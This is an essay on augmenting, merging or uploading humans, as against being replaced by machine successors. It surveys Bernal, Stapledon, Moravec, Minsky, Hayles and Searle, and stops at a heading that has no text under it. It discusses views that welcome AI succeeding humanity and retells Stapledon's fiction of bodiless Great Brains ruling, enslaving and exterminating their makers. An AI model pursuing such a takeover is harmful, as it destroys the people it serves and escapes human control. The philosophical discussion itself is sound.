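# Should Humans Be Augmented or Uploaded Rather Than Left Behind by Machine Successors?

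## What it means to carry people, culture or feeling into a new kind of mind

A machine successor is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that takes over humans' leading role in the world. Humans might then survive with little influence over events, which is the usual meaning of "left behind", or they might die out. Or something human might continue inside the new kind of mind. This last possibility is carrying over (some authors say "porting"), and it can apply to a person, a culture or a range of emotions. The physicist J. D. Bernal described a version of it in 1929, and philosophers, engineers and economists have since argued over whether it could work and whether anyone should want it.

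In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who later became chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, guessed that humans would either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out how to join with the machines. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay that quotes him, argues that humans will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without some fusion of people and machines. The Nation (2026) contrasted Altman's post with a more recent statement, in which he wanted tools to "augment and elevate people" and not "entities to replace them". According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the idea of letting AI succeed humanity has gained momentum in recent years, and some of its supporters explicitly oppose tormenting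 or destroying humans in the process.

Augmenting, merging and uploading are very different procedures, and "humanity" can mean several things that a procedure might save or lose. An invented example helps to keep them apart. A singer in a fishing village knows about two hundred songs, most of them from her grandmother, and sings them at weddings and wakes. She has sung the laments differently since her brother drowned three winters ago.

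### Five routes

Augmentation raises a living person's abilities through implants, drugs, genetic changes or a close connection to machines. The singer might take a drug that sharpens her memory for verses, or wear an implant that restores her hearing, and she would still be a biological human. Ordinary AI tools are a mild form of augmentation. *AI as IA* (2025), a survey of AI as a way to amplify human intellect, predicts that these everyday uses will remain for some time because a true fusion of humans and machines faces large technical obstacles. It also predicts that the case for fusion will grow stronger as AI threatens to make people obsolete at work and even in moral deliberation.

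Merging joins a human brain and an AI so closely that they work as one hybrid mind. Altman used the word more loosely, for anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. If the singer merged with her AI partner in the narrow sense, they would share memories and decisions, and it might be impossible to say which of them had composed a new verse.

Gradual replacement swaps a brain's parts for artificial ones, a few at a time, while the person stays awake. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a version in which tiny robots enter the brain and each attaches to a single neuron. The robot learns to reproduce the neuron's behaviour and connections, takes its place, and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. If every substitute worked perfectly, a singer could perform throughout the procedure without noticing it.

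An upload is a mind that runs on a computer and was copied or converted from a particular person's brain. Chalmers treats gradual replacement as one form of uploading, but the scanning forms differ enough from it to deserve a separate name. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. Nondestructive uploading would scan the brain and leave it intact, so the person and the upload could both wake the next morning. Chalmers adds a more speculative form, in which a superintelligent machine reconstructs a dead person from brain scans, recordings, writings and the testimony of others.

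Uploading a person by scanning their brain depends on whole brain emulation, a computer model of that particular brain detailed enough to behave as it would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, down to a chosen level of biological detail.

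An AI trained on human culture learns patterns from the texts, recordings and images that people have left, without copying anyone's brain. By the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, it is at most a simulation of any one person. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary or a singer's recordings contain far too little information to determine the state of the person's brain.

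In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, published by Tech Policy Press, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes uploading people from replacing them with AI systems, and opposes both. Advocates of uploading hope to go on living as the new minds, whereas a system such as ChatGPT is a separate entity from the start. Torres thinks this hope is incoherent because selves cannot be duplicated.

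### Four things that might survive

The singer is an individual person, and her survival is different from the survival of someone exactly like her. Chalmers imagines an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has all his qualities. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. So even if an upload had every one of the singer's memories, people could still dispute whether she had survived.

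Her village is part of a human population, biological people who live together and have children. A village outlives each of its members, so a population's survival doesn't depend on any one person's. A population can also outlast most of what people admire in it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, so that *Homo sapiens* survives but complex language, art and science do not. She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that an earlier one existed. In the opposite case, uploads or conscious AIs continue science, art and emotional life after the last human is gone.

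The word "humanity" causes much confusion in such cases. Torres (2025) observes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists count any suitable successor as human, even a wholly nonbiological one. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without human extinction. Two people may then both say they oppose human extinction, although one wants to preserve the present species and the other would welcome its replacement by posthumans. Posthumans are beings descended from humans or made from them, with abilities that far exceed any present human's.

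Culture covers language, art, custom and shared memory. In the example, it covers the songs and the occasions for singing them. A complete set of recordings would preserve the songs in one sense, but UNESCO's *What Is Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2011) places the importance of living heritage in the knowledge and skill that one generation passes to the next. The UNESCO Convention of 2003, as summarised in Memorial University's *Types of ICH*, adds that such heritage is constantly re-created. By this measure, the tradition lasts only while someone learns the laments, sings them at wakes and changes them, as the singer did after her brother's death. The Convention was written for human communities, groups and individuals, so it offers little help in deciding whether machines that sang to one another would be continuing the tradition or starting a new one.

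Emotional life here means the capacity to feel. A machine might write an accurate account of grief, or produce a voice that catches in the right places, and feel nothing. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares the word "emotion" with "memory". Remembering is an experience for a person, but a laptop's memory is only its ability to store and retrieve information. "Emotion" can likewise mean a feeling or a function. Rust was writing about research that the AI company Anthropic released in April 2026 on its language model Claude. The researchers found internal patterns that correspond to emotion concepts, and when they artificially activated the pattern for "desperate", Claude's behaviour changed. Rust sees no evidence that Claude feels anything. A machine can therefore go beyond outward display and have an inner state that functions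 in some ways like an emotion, perhaps without feeling anything.

These four things may depend on one another. In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, the historian Michael Bess argues that a machine could have human personhood only if it had hormones, pain, hunger and lapses of memory, as well as parents, friends, enemies, jealousies and a moral code. If Bess is right, an upload of the singer without her village, or without a body that tires and aches, would soon become someone unlike her.

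The table below gives what each route would keep if it worked as its advocates intend.

| Route | The person (the singer) | The population (her village) | Culture (her songs and customs) | Emotional life (her grief) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Keeps her, with greater abilities | Keeps a biological population, some of it altered | Keeps the songs in use among living people | Keeps her capacity to feel, perhaps with changes |
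| Merging | Keeps her as part of a hybrid | Keeps human bodies, each joined to an AI | Keeps the songs in use, now with an AI taking part | Keeps her capacity to feel, within a larger mind |
| Gradual replacement | Keeps her through an unbroken waking life | Keeps no biological humans if everyone converts | Keeps whatever the converted people know and go on doing | Keeps her capacity to feel, in artificial parts |
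| Uploading | Keeps her memories, skills and character in an upload that advocates regard as her | Keeps no biological humans if everyone uploads destructively | Keeps whatever the uploaded people know and go on doing | Keeps her capacity to feel, on a computer |
| Training an AI on human culture | Keeps traces of her style, but no person | Keeps no one | Keeps the recorded songs and their patterns, and can produce new ones | Keeps descriptions and displays of grief; feeling is not required |

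### Functionalism, moral status and the barrier

The entries for feeling under gradual replacement and uploading hold only if artificial parts can support feeling. The usual reason for thinking they can is functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong, a desire for it to stop, anxiety and wincing. On this account, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether the state consists of nerve activity or events in silicon. A functionalist can say the same of grief. Biological theorists reply that only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, an upload of the singer would act as if it mourned her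 brother but feel no grief.

Moral status is the standing that makes a being's interests count for their own sake, and it explains why losing the singer is a different kind of loss from losing her songs. The book chapter *Moral Status* holds that only beings with interests have this standing, and that paintings and cars lack it because nothing can go well or badly for them. Songs lack it too, so although people may have strong reasons to save them, those reasons come from the singers and listeners. An upload that could suffer would have interests of its own, which would limit how the people running the computer could treat it. Deleting it would therefore be very different from deleting a file of songs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that beings with full moral status have very strong protection against killing, experimentation and the direct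 infliction of suffering.

Unchanged humans are people who remain biological and unaugmented after others have changed. A barrier is a lasting division between them and their successors in understanding, power, moral standing or shared life. If the singer uploaded and her neighbours did not, she might think a thousand times faster than they speak, and she might come to find the weddings where she used to sing unbearably slow.

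### The questions in dispute

Whether a person can be carried over into a computer is both a philosophical and a technical question. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, found that most participants thought digital minds, meaning computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, were possible in principle. Uploading requires more than this, because a computer might support a mind without anyone being able to transfer a particular person's mind to it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to distinguish single cells and single electrical spikes. They do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality.

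Even if engineers overcome these obstacles and the upload plainly grieves, we would still have to ask whether it is the woman who lost her brother or a new person who inherited her sorrow. Only extreme forms of augmentation raise this question, and a model trained on her recordings hardly raises it at all.

Whether carrying anything over is worthwhile depends on which of the four things people value, and why. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, as Finneron-Burns reads them, care chiefly about intelligence and moral agency, and would count suitable machine minds as part of humanity. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her account humanity would have ended even in a world of brilliant, contented uploads. She concedes that anyone who insists on human bodies must explain why bodies matter. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams,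 she suggests that they may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but they matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Torres distinguishes two possible harms of extinction: the deaths and suffering involved in going extinct, and the absence of humans afterwards. A slow, voluntary move into computers might avoid most of the first and still bring about the second.

Even a successful transfer might not last. Uploads would share their world with other minds, some of them cheaper to run and with no urge to stop work and sing, and competition could favour uploads that removed their own grief. Some of the villagers would probably refuse to be uploaded. Their future would depend on whether the successors still understood them, still owed them anything, and left them the means to live as they chose.

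## Mechanised humans and machine heirs from Bernal to Moravec, 1929–1999

Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) raised most of these questions before anyone had built an electronic computer. The three enemies in its title are the material world, the human body, and the confused desires of the human mind. Bernal imagined successors who were people with rebuilt bodies, and eventually rebuilt brains, and who might leave everyone else behind. Sixty years later, the roboticist Hans Moravec described two kinds of successor, uploaded humans and machines built by humans, and he was happy with either.

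### Bernal's brain in a cylinder

Bernal considered changing the species through its germ cells, the method the biologist J. B. S. Haldane favoured, but judged it slow and limited by what flesh and blood can do. He preferred surgery and chemistry. He complained that a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in food and need exercise, while adding little to the mental life he thought mattered.

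Bernal offered his scheme as a fable in which an eminent physiologist breaks his neck in an accident and has to choose between his body and his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive by supplying it with fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so they attach its nerves to electrical apparatus that carries signals in and commands out. He also allowed for a slower start, in which people connected some of their spare nerves to new sense organs for radio waves, infrared light or X-rays.

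Bernal thought the operation could become the normal end of an ordinary life if the results were tolerable. A person would first spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in a natural body, free to dance, write poetry and make love. Bernal called this the larval stage. The chrysalis stage would follow, with a long and unpleasant course of surgery and then re-education. The person would emerge as a brain in a short rigid cylinder, bathed in fluid and fed by an artificial heart, lungs and gut. They would handle objects with jointed appendages like a crustacean's, and see and hear at great distances through detached sense organs. The brain might last three hundred or even a thousand years. This is an extreme form of augmentation rather than uploading, because the original living brain still does all the thinking.

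Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to a machine, they could also connect it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or by radio. People would at first use such links to share thoughts while they worked together, but the links would eventually become permanent, and several brains would function as one organism. Each brain would keep some individuality, since its internal connections would be denser than its connections to the others. As old members died, new ones would join, and most of the memories and feelings of the dead would already have passed into a common stock. Bernal concluded that the compound individual would be immortal, barring cataclysms. That is plausible for the group, but it is less clear that a dead member would have survived, because the experience in that member's own brain would have stopped, whatever the others remembered.

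Bernal then imagined synthetic parts taking over memory and reflexes, and later the work of single brain cells. He asserted that replacing a cell with an artificial device would preserve the continuity of consciousness. Gradual replacement depends on this assumption, but he gave no argument for it. By the end, only a vestige of the biological inheritance would remain, and the new life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit" of the old.

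Whether it could keep the spirit depends on what happens to feeling, about which Bernal was much less confident. The human mind had evolved with a body, and he expected people to alter the body before they knew what this would do to the mind. The results might wreck the organism or greatly enlarge its powers. He thought sexual drives would survive in an unrecognisable form, with part of their energy going into research and a larger part into art. He asked, "What is to be the future of feeling?", but had little to guide him, since he could not tell whether the coldness of modern intellectuals was a development or a perversion.

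Bernal's best guess was that feelings would come under conscious control, so that a mechanised person could call up whatever mood suited the task. He considered this power far too dangerous for people as they are, because most would settle into permanent ecstasy, but he supposed that their successors would have learned that happiness is not the purpose of life. The capacity to feel would survive, but its role would change. The singer grieves because her brother drowned. If she could turn her grief on for a performance and off for the journey home, it would depend more on her plans than on his death, and it may not be the emotion people had hoped to preserve.

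### Bernal's divided species

Bernal did not expect everyone to enter the cylinder. He admitted that imagining these changes filled him with distaste, and he expected most people to feel it far more strongly. Faster change would provoke a more violent reaction, but it would also give more power to the people bringing it about. The conflict between "humanizers" and "mechanizers" might therefore end with neither side winning and humanity split into two kinds. He called this "di-morphism", from the biologists' term for a species with two distinct forms.

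Bernal found a precedent in evolution, where some fish became land animals but more stayed in the sea. But he also noted that humans by then formed virtually one society, and that no ruling class had ever separated from the rest for good. Aristocrats differed from other people only superficially and did not keep moving ahead. Either they fell or their advantages spread to everyone.

A scientific elite could be different, because it could hold its position only by continually increasing its power over nature. Bernal imagined scientists running the world as an efficient machine for food and comfort while they pursued their own research. Psychology would help them keep the majority docile and convinced that it was free. Once some of the scientists began to rebuild their bodies and settle in space, there would be "an effective bar between the altered and the non-altered humanity". Bernal did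 not explain in detail how this barrier would work. His remarks on aristocracy suggest that it would hold because outsiders can copy a ruling class's manners and schooling but not a new nervous system.

He estimated that the changed group would be about ten per cent of the world's population and would include technicians, experts and others who thought as they did. Leaving everyone else alone would spare them the struggle of converting the whole species and reduce the hostility they faced. If the majority had peace and plenty, it might see them as useful fanatics who chose to distort their bodies. The majority would be unable to do anything by the time it understood that something terrifying had happened.

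Bernal then considered what was holding the species together. Science needed more and more recruits, both routine workers for laboratories that were coming to resemble factories and first-class minds for difficult theoretical work. Because nobody could tell which infants would become geniuses, science depended on educating the whole population to find the few it needed. New scientists therefore kept arriving from every part of society, which reinforced what Bernal considered the strongest tie, scientists' emotional solidarity with other people. Outside their work they were much like their neighbours. They felt they were serving humanity even when they invented depth charges, and the suggestion that they were abandoning most of it would have shocked them.

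Bernal expected both ties to weaken. As scientists became more important, they would control large funds of their own, and scientific corporations might become nearly independent states whose experiments outsiders could no longer judge. He thought this would go furthest in a secure Soviet state, where scientific institutions would gradually become the government. Scientists would then identify with the progress of science more than with any class, nation or wider humanity. The rest of the population would be brought up to rank scientific values above moral and political ones, and so would be less likely to resist.

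This explains the loss of solidarity better than it explains the end of recruitment. A larger and more difficult science would presumably need more talent from outside, and that need could keep the two groups in contact long after they had stopped feeling like one people. In Bernal's text, the need for open recruitment would end if someone learned to identify a genius in the egg, or to make one out of any child by education. He also foresaw an authority that would control the quantity and quality of the population. His division therefore depends on a biological or educational advance as well as on a change of loyalties.

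Bernal described two possible outcomes for the people left behind. If one planet had no room for both types, the better organised would reduce the numbers of the others, in self-defence, until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the changed people had moved into space, the old kind could keep the Earth, which might become "a human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants never suspected that anyone was observing or experimenting on them. Bernal thought this arrangement should please both scientists and humanists, but sensed that it somehow didn't. He gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of coming true.

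The zoo is a difficult case for anyone who asks only that humanity survive. Its people would be biological humans whose songs and grief were real, so individuals, population, culture and emotional life could all continue. But they would have no say in their own future and would not know that they lacked one.

### Stapledon's Great Brains

Bernal left open whether his successors would be emotional or rational. A year later, in *Last and First Men*, Stapledon (1930) imagined purely rational minds. The novel follows a succession of human species over an immense span of time. Stapledon called it an essay in myth and said he was not attempting prophecy.

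The third of these species, the Third Men, love living things and practise a "vital art" of reshaping them. One party decides to breed for intelligence alone and have machines perform every other bodily function. Its opponents object that a human being is essentially an animal and should develop as a whole. The breeders' first success, a brain twelve feet across, lives four years and dies insane. Some centuries later they induce the cells of an embryonic brain to grow through the pigeon-holes of a concrete turret forty feet wide, with pumps and a chemical plant in place of a heart and gut.

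The mind in the turret is curious and likes to construct things, but it feels no fear, anger, sexual desire, tenderness or gratitude. It soon surpasses its teachers, and it learns to rule the emotional Third Men by studying their behaviour, much as a skilled trainer learns to handle animals. After three thousand years it designs about ten thousand others like itself, called the Great Brains.

The Brains' research flourishes for another three thousand years and then stalls. They know almost everything about the surface of things but feel that they understand nothing. An ordinary mind could turn to company, exercise or art, but these mean nothing to the Brains. They decide to multiply their number a thousandfold, slaughter all useless animals, and keep the vital art for themselves. The Third Men, who made them, rebel and stop the food supply. The Brains respond with an army of telepathically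 controlled slaves and wipe out the Third Men, except for the docile slave breed and a few caged specimens.

The victory gives the Brains no new knowledge. They torture the captives in experiments that last thousands of years, hoping to discover a better design for a brain. They unexpectedly learn that some of the captives' desires are accidental cravings that clear thought would dismiss, but that the captives also value one another, art, and the life of the body with the same clear conviction that the Brains feel about knowledge. The Brains conclude that their worst defect is "the limitation of their insight into values", which they trace to their lack of a body and of the lower parts of a brain.

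The Brains cannot repair this flaw in themselves, so they design a new species without it. The Fifth Men have large, healthy bodies, live for three thousand years, and feel the whole range of human emotion, with no passion strong enough to run out of control. The Brains fail to understand the Fifth Men and try to tyrannise them. The Fifth Men destroy the Brains in a war that throws the Fifth Men themselves back into barbarism. Much later they build a civilisation devoted to art, science and philosophy. They keep one continent wild, and people go there for years at a time to hunt and farm with primitive tools, to keep in touch with older human values.

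Stapledon invented the Brains' blindness to value, so the episode is not evidence about real bodiless minds. But it does separate two abilities that are easy to confuse, feeling love and understanding why love matters to those who feel it. The Brains come to understand this by observation but never feel love themselves. Stapledon compares them to a blind race that studies physics and then invents eyes. If such understanding is possible, successors without emotions could still decide that emotional life was worth continuing in other beings, though the Brains decide this only after exterminating nearly everyone who had emotions.

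### Moravec's transfer procedure

Moravec worked on mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and his book *Mind Children* (1988) moved the subject from rebuilt bodies to computers. In *After Life*, adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) first used the retina to estimate when machines would match the brain. The retina has about a million output fibres, each carrying some ten results a second, and computer-vision programs needed at least a hundred instructions to produce one. The retina therefore does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

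The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach Moravec's figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. A tenfold error in the compromise factor would shift these dates by less than seven years. The assumption that the rest of the brain resembles the retina is more doubtful. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, objected that scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do to put much trust in such an extrapolation.

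Moravec disliked the prospect of living for ages while superintelligent machines explained their discoveries to him in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not prevent this, because protein is fragile and neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He called a genetically improved human "a second-rate kind of robot". Moving a living brain into a robot body, which was roughly Bernal's plan, would leave the brain as slow as before, so Moravec wanted to move the mind out of the brain.

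His procedure begins with the patient awake, under local anaesthetic, beside a computer with no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons. From these measurements and a general knowledge of brain structure, the surgeon writes a program that models the layer and runs it on the computer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs almost match those of the tissue.

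The patient then gets a button that, while held down, makes electrodes override the neurons near the layer and feed them the program's output instead of the tissue's. The patient presses and releases it several times and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue, whose output no longer has any effect, and moves to the next layer. Each new program exchanges signals with the earlier ones and with the remaining brain. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient opens the eyes of a new body in a style, colour and material of his or her choice.

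The button can show that the patient still behaves and speaks as before, but Penrose doubted that it could show more. A patient might not notice losing one small region of the brain, and as the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would remain to notice anything. Awareness could fade while the computer went on reporting that all was well. Penrose also complained that Moravec treated thought as computation without mentioning that this was disputed. If Moravec was wrong, Penrose warned, humans might surrender the planet to robots that felt nothing.

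### The person as a pattern

Even if the computer is conscious, the patient might have died during the operation and left a replica. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec called the view behind this worry "body identity" because it ties a person to a particular piece of matter. He proposed "pattern identity" instead, defining a person as the pattern and process going on in a head and body and calling the rest "mere jelly". On this view, whatever preserves the process preserves the person.

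He supported this with an analogy to a written message. The sentence "I am not jelly" may pass through a keyboard, a computer and thousands of printed books, yet it is still one message, and it lasts until the final copy is gone. In the same way, two identical copies of a person are one person at the instant of copying, then gradually become two people as their experiences diverge. Destroying one copy immediately would kill nobody, but destroying it after a year would be murder. A recent backup would save most of a person, losing only the experiences since the recording.

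The analogy assumes what the critic denies. Someone about to undergo the procedure cares about waking up afterwards, while a message has no interest in which of its copies survives. Philosophers have since tested the pattern view with many cases of copying and replacement. Moravec himself applied the view loosely. Besides the surgical method, he suggested a wearable computer that would watch its owner for years, learn to imitate every response, and take over the owner's life at death. Such a device might only simulate its owner, without the process in the head that Moravec's definition requires.

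Moravec's account of life after the transfer also raises doubts about how long a person's identity would last. The converted person turns a speed control and thinks a thousand times faster. Ordinary life would be unbearably dull at that pace, so one of the first changes people make to their own programs is to delay the onset of boredom. This is Bernal's conscious control of feeling, now carried out by editing software. People also merge their memories with those of others. Because others will always have better skills, the incentive to adopt them will be overwhelming, and eventually most of what anyone remembers will have happened to someone else. Moravec had set out to find a way of joining the machines "without loss of personal identity", but he ended by predicting that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning as fragments of minds combined and separated. By his own forecast,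 the singer might survive the transfer itself and later lose her separate identity.

### Machines as heirs to culture

Moravec's other argument for welcoming machines did not involve surgery. He pointed out that genes are only one way humans pass on what they have learned. People also learn by example and through language, and printing, libraries and computers have greatly enlarged this cultural inheritance. In passages from *Mind Children* collected by organism.earth, he observed that culture still depended on biological humans, but machines were doing more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines could build, repair and improve themselves, culture could pass "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery". He called this a genetic takeover, a phrase he also used in the title of an academic chapter, *Human Culture* (1989).

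The argument also reflects regret that much of what a person struggled to learn dies with them, while their genes survive in children and relatives. If minds and their contents matter more than genes, a robot that had absorbed a person's knowledge could be a closer heir than a grandchild who had not. The singer's village might similarly think that a stranger who learned all two hundred songs had inherited something that a tone-deaf nephew had missed.

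The argument establishes that machines could inherit culture, but not that they would inherit all of it. Machines that reproduced and improved themselves would certainly need to inherit engineering. They would have no comparable need for laments, and might store the songs without keeping the tradition going.

In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for The New Yorker, the novelist and poet Brad Leithauser (1989) raised a related doubt about art. He argued that people can appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* from distant times and places because they share the makers' uncertainty and helplessness in the face of death. Beings with backup copies would not share it. Their own art might be extraordinary, he wrote, but much of what humans now revere would "suffer in translation". Leithauser also noticed that Moravec first put "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for signals that make a robot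 more or less likely to repeat an action, then dropped the marks and wrote as though the robots felt them. If the robots do not feel pleasure or pain, they might inherit every human song without knowing what it was like to need one.

### Converts and children

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, took up Moravec's phrase "mind-children" in his Scientific American article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). He began with the body's failures. Natural selection favours genes that help people raise children but does little for them afterwards, so medicine can repair one organ after another without raising the maximum human lifespan. The brain is limited too, and Minsky cited experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research in which people never learned and retained more than about two bits of information per second. At that rate, studying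 twelve hours a day for a hundred years would yield roughly three billion bits, less than a compact disc held.

Minsky proposed replacing every part of the body and eventually every part of the brain. Exchanging one brain for another would lose the knowledge and processes that make up the patient's identity, so the replacement would have to copy what each part does. He thought this was feasible because biological systems tolerate considerable variation in their smaller component systems, so a copy would need to reproduce only those functions of each part that have important effects on other parts. This turns functionalism into an engineering specification, but it leaves open which effects are important. If a neuron's slow chemical influence on mood is left out as negligible, the copy may remember everything but have a different temperament.

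He accepted that people who did this would be "making ourselves into machines". When he asked whether machines would then replace humans, he declined to think in terms of "us" and "them". He wrote that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children", and that the present generation's job is to make sure the long work of evolution is not wasted. He also wanted ethics to consider the rights of entities larger than individuals, such as cultures, which he called "super-persons". Anyone who holds that view has a reason to welcome any heir who can keep a culture alive.

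Both men recommended that humans turn themselves into machines, and both held that machines would be acceptable heirs if humans did not. Moravec made both proposals in a 1995 interview with Wired, extracts of which are kept by Elon University. "We can change ourselves," he said, and humans could also build "Robot children" suited to the new conditions. He denied that this would be extinction, because robots would continue humanity as each new generation of children does.

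The proposals are compatible, but only conversion would let people now alive see that future for themselves. Calling the machines children relies heavily on associations with human children. Human children have bodies and feelings like their parents', which is much of why parents can trust them with the future, and no species disappears when they grow up. People still easily confuse converting themselves with producing heirs. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) reports a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their minds instead. Uploading would preserve the guests but would not by itself produce anybody new.

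In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) said that whether humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself was a matter of one's point of view, so he saw little conflict between the two outcomes. In the talk he described Earth around 2050 as a comfortable retirement home, where automated companies support biological humans, who alone can vote. Converted humans would be too dangerous to live there. Anyone who wanted to go beyond broad biological limits would have to give up legal standing as a human being, along with police protection, a guaranteed income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a homestead in space.

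Moravec's arrangement is nearly the same as Bernal's zoo, with the old kind on Earth and the new kind in space. But Bernal's separation grows out of altered bodies and secretive science, and the people left behind find out too late, whereas Moravec's unchanged humans impose it by law to protect themselves. That law holds only while their votes can control companies far more intelligent than they are. Moravec relied on laws built into the companies' own motives, and admitted that these would lose force among companies that had drifted away from Earth.

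Moravec expected former humans and former companies in space to redesign themselves continually and trade improvements until their different origins were hard to detect. He thought the former humans would stay decent, partly because immortals have long memories and a good reputation is useful. If he was right that their origins would become hard to detect, the choice between conversion and machine children has little effect on who is in space a few centuries later, though it does affect who sets out. He also came to doubt how well human minds would fare in a digital economy.

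### Hayles and the missing body

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected to the premise behind these proposals, that a mind can leave its body. She traced the idea to the beginnings of computing. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge has to tell a human from a machine by their typed answers, so the players' bodies play no part in the test. Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener had defined information as distinct from whatever carries it. Hayles argued that this made it easy to picture information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could flow from a brain into a computer without loss. She called Moravec's operation the "Moravec test". It was meant to show that machines could hold a human consciousness, as Turing's test was meant to show that they could think.

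In *H-*, a later essay for Metanexus, Hayles explained what was wrong with that step. Shannon's measure depends on how likely a message was among all those that someone might have sent, and it ignores what the message means. Engineers can use it to design a telephone line, but not to determine whether a person would survive being transmitted. In a passage quoted in *Posthumanity*, Hayles described the resulting outlook, in which people come to see the body as the first prosthesis they learned to use, and replacing it with another seems to be more of the same.

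A belief can have a doubtful history and still be true, so the genealogy alone does not refute Moravec. Hayles's claim that thinking gets its specific character from the body that does it is more damaging. If she is right, the singer's grief is partly a tight throat and a weight in the chest, and a perfect record of her brain's activity would miss some of it.

Moravec could answer the objection that thought depends on the body. He defined a person as the process in the head *and body*, so the pattern already includes whatever the throat and chest contribute. He wrote in *Robots That Rove* that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility", and *Mind Children* describes deliberate reasoning as a thin layer over a far older ability to sense and move. The uploaded patients he imagined also wake up in bodies. He could therefore agree that every mind needs a body but deny that it needs its original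 one. If hormones and heartbeat shape thought, engineers could simulate them too.

The reply defends Moravec's definition, but the operation he describes does not satisfy it. His surgeon scans only the brain and lets the rest of the patient die, and the patient picks a new body to suit their taste. To meet the definition, the surgeon would have to record the whole organism, and the person's new body and pace of life would have to stay close enough to the old ones for the recorded process to continue. That would rule out many of the things that attracted Moravec to the idea, such as thinking a thousand times faster or visiting a neutron star in a body made of neutrons.

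The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* extends the objection beyond the moment of transfer. As people age, changes in their bodies alter what they long for and what they owe to others, and a machine body would bring far larger changes. The essay compares a machine self looking back at its human original to an adult looking at a picture of a baby, with only other people's word that the two are the same person. The comparison partly supports Moravec, since hardly anyone believes that the baby died. But it also suggests that an upload could be the same person as the singer and still care as little for her songs as she now does for her baby rattle.

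## Whether an uploaded person survives and can feel, 1992–2026

Even a technically perfect version of Moravec's operation could fail the singer in two ways. The upload might feel nothing, or it might feel everything she felt and still be somebody else. Either can happen without the other. An exact duplicate, like Chalmers's twin, would grieve as she does without being her. If the singer fell into a permanent coma, she would feel nothing, but on some theories she would still be the same person.

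### Searle's silicon brain

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle imagined doctors replacing a failing brain with silicon chips, bit by bit. In the outcome philosophers have discussed most, the patient's experience shrinks with each new chip until none is left, while their behaviour stays the same. Partway through, the doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to shout that they are going blind, but hears their own voice answer, "I see a red object in front of me."

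Searle was describing a possibility and had no evidence that silicon would have this effect. But his case, like Penrose's objection to Moravec's button, shows why normal behaviour after the operation might not reassure anyone who thought about it carefully.

### The fading-qualia argument

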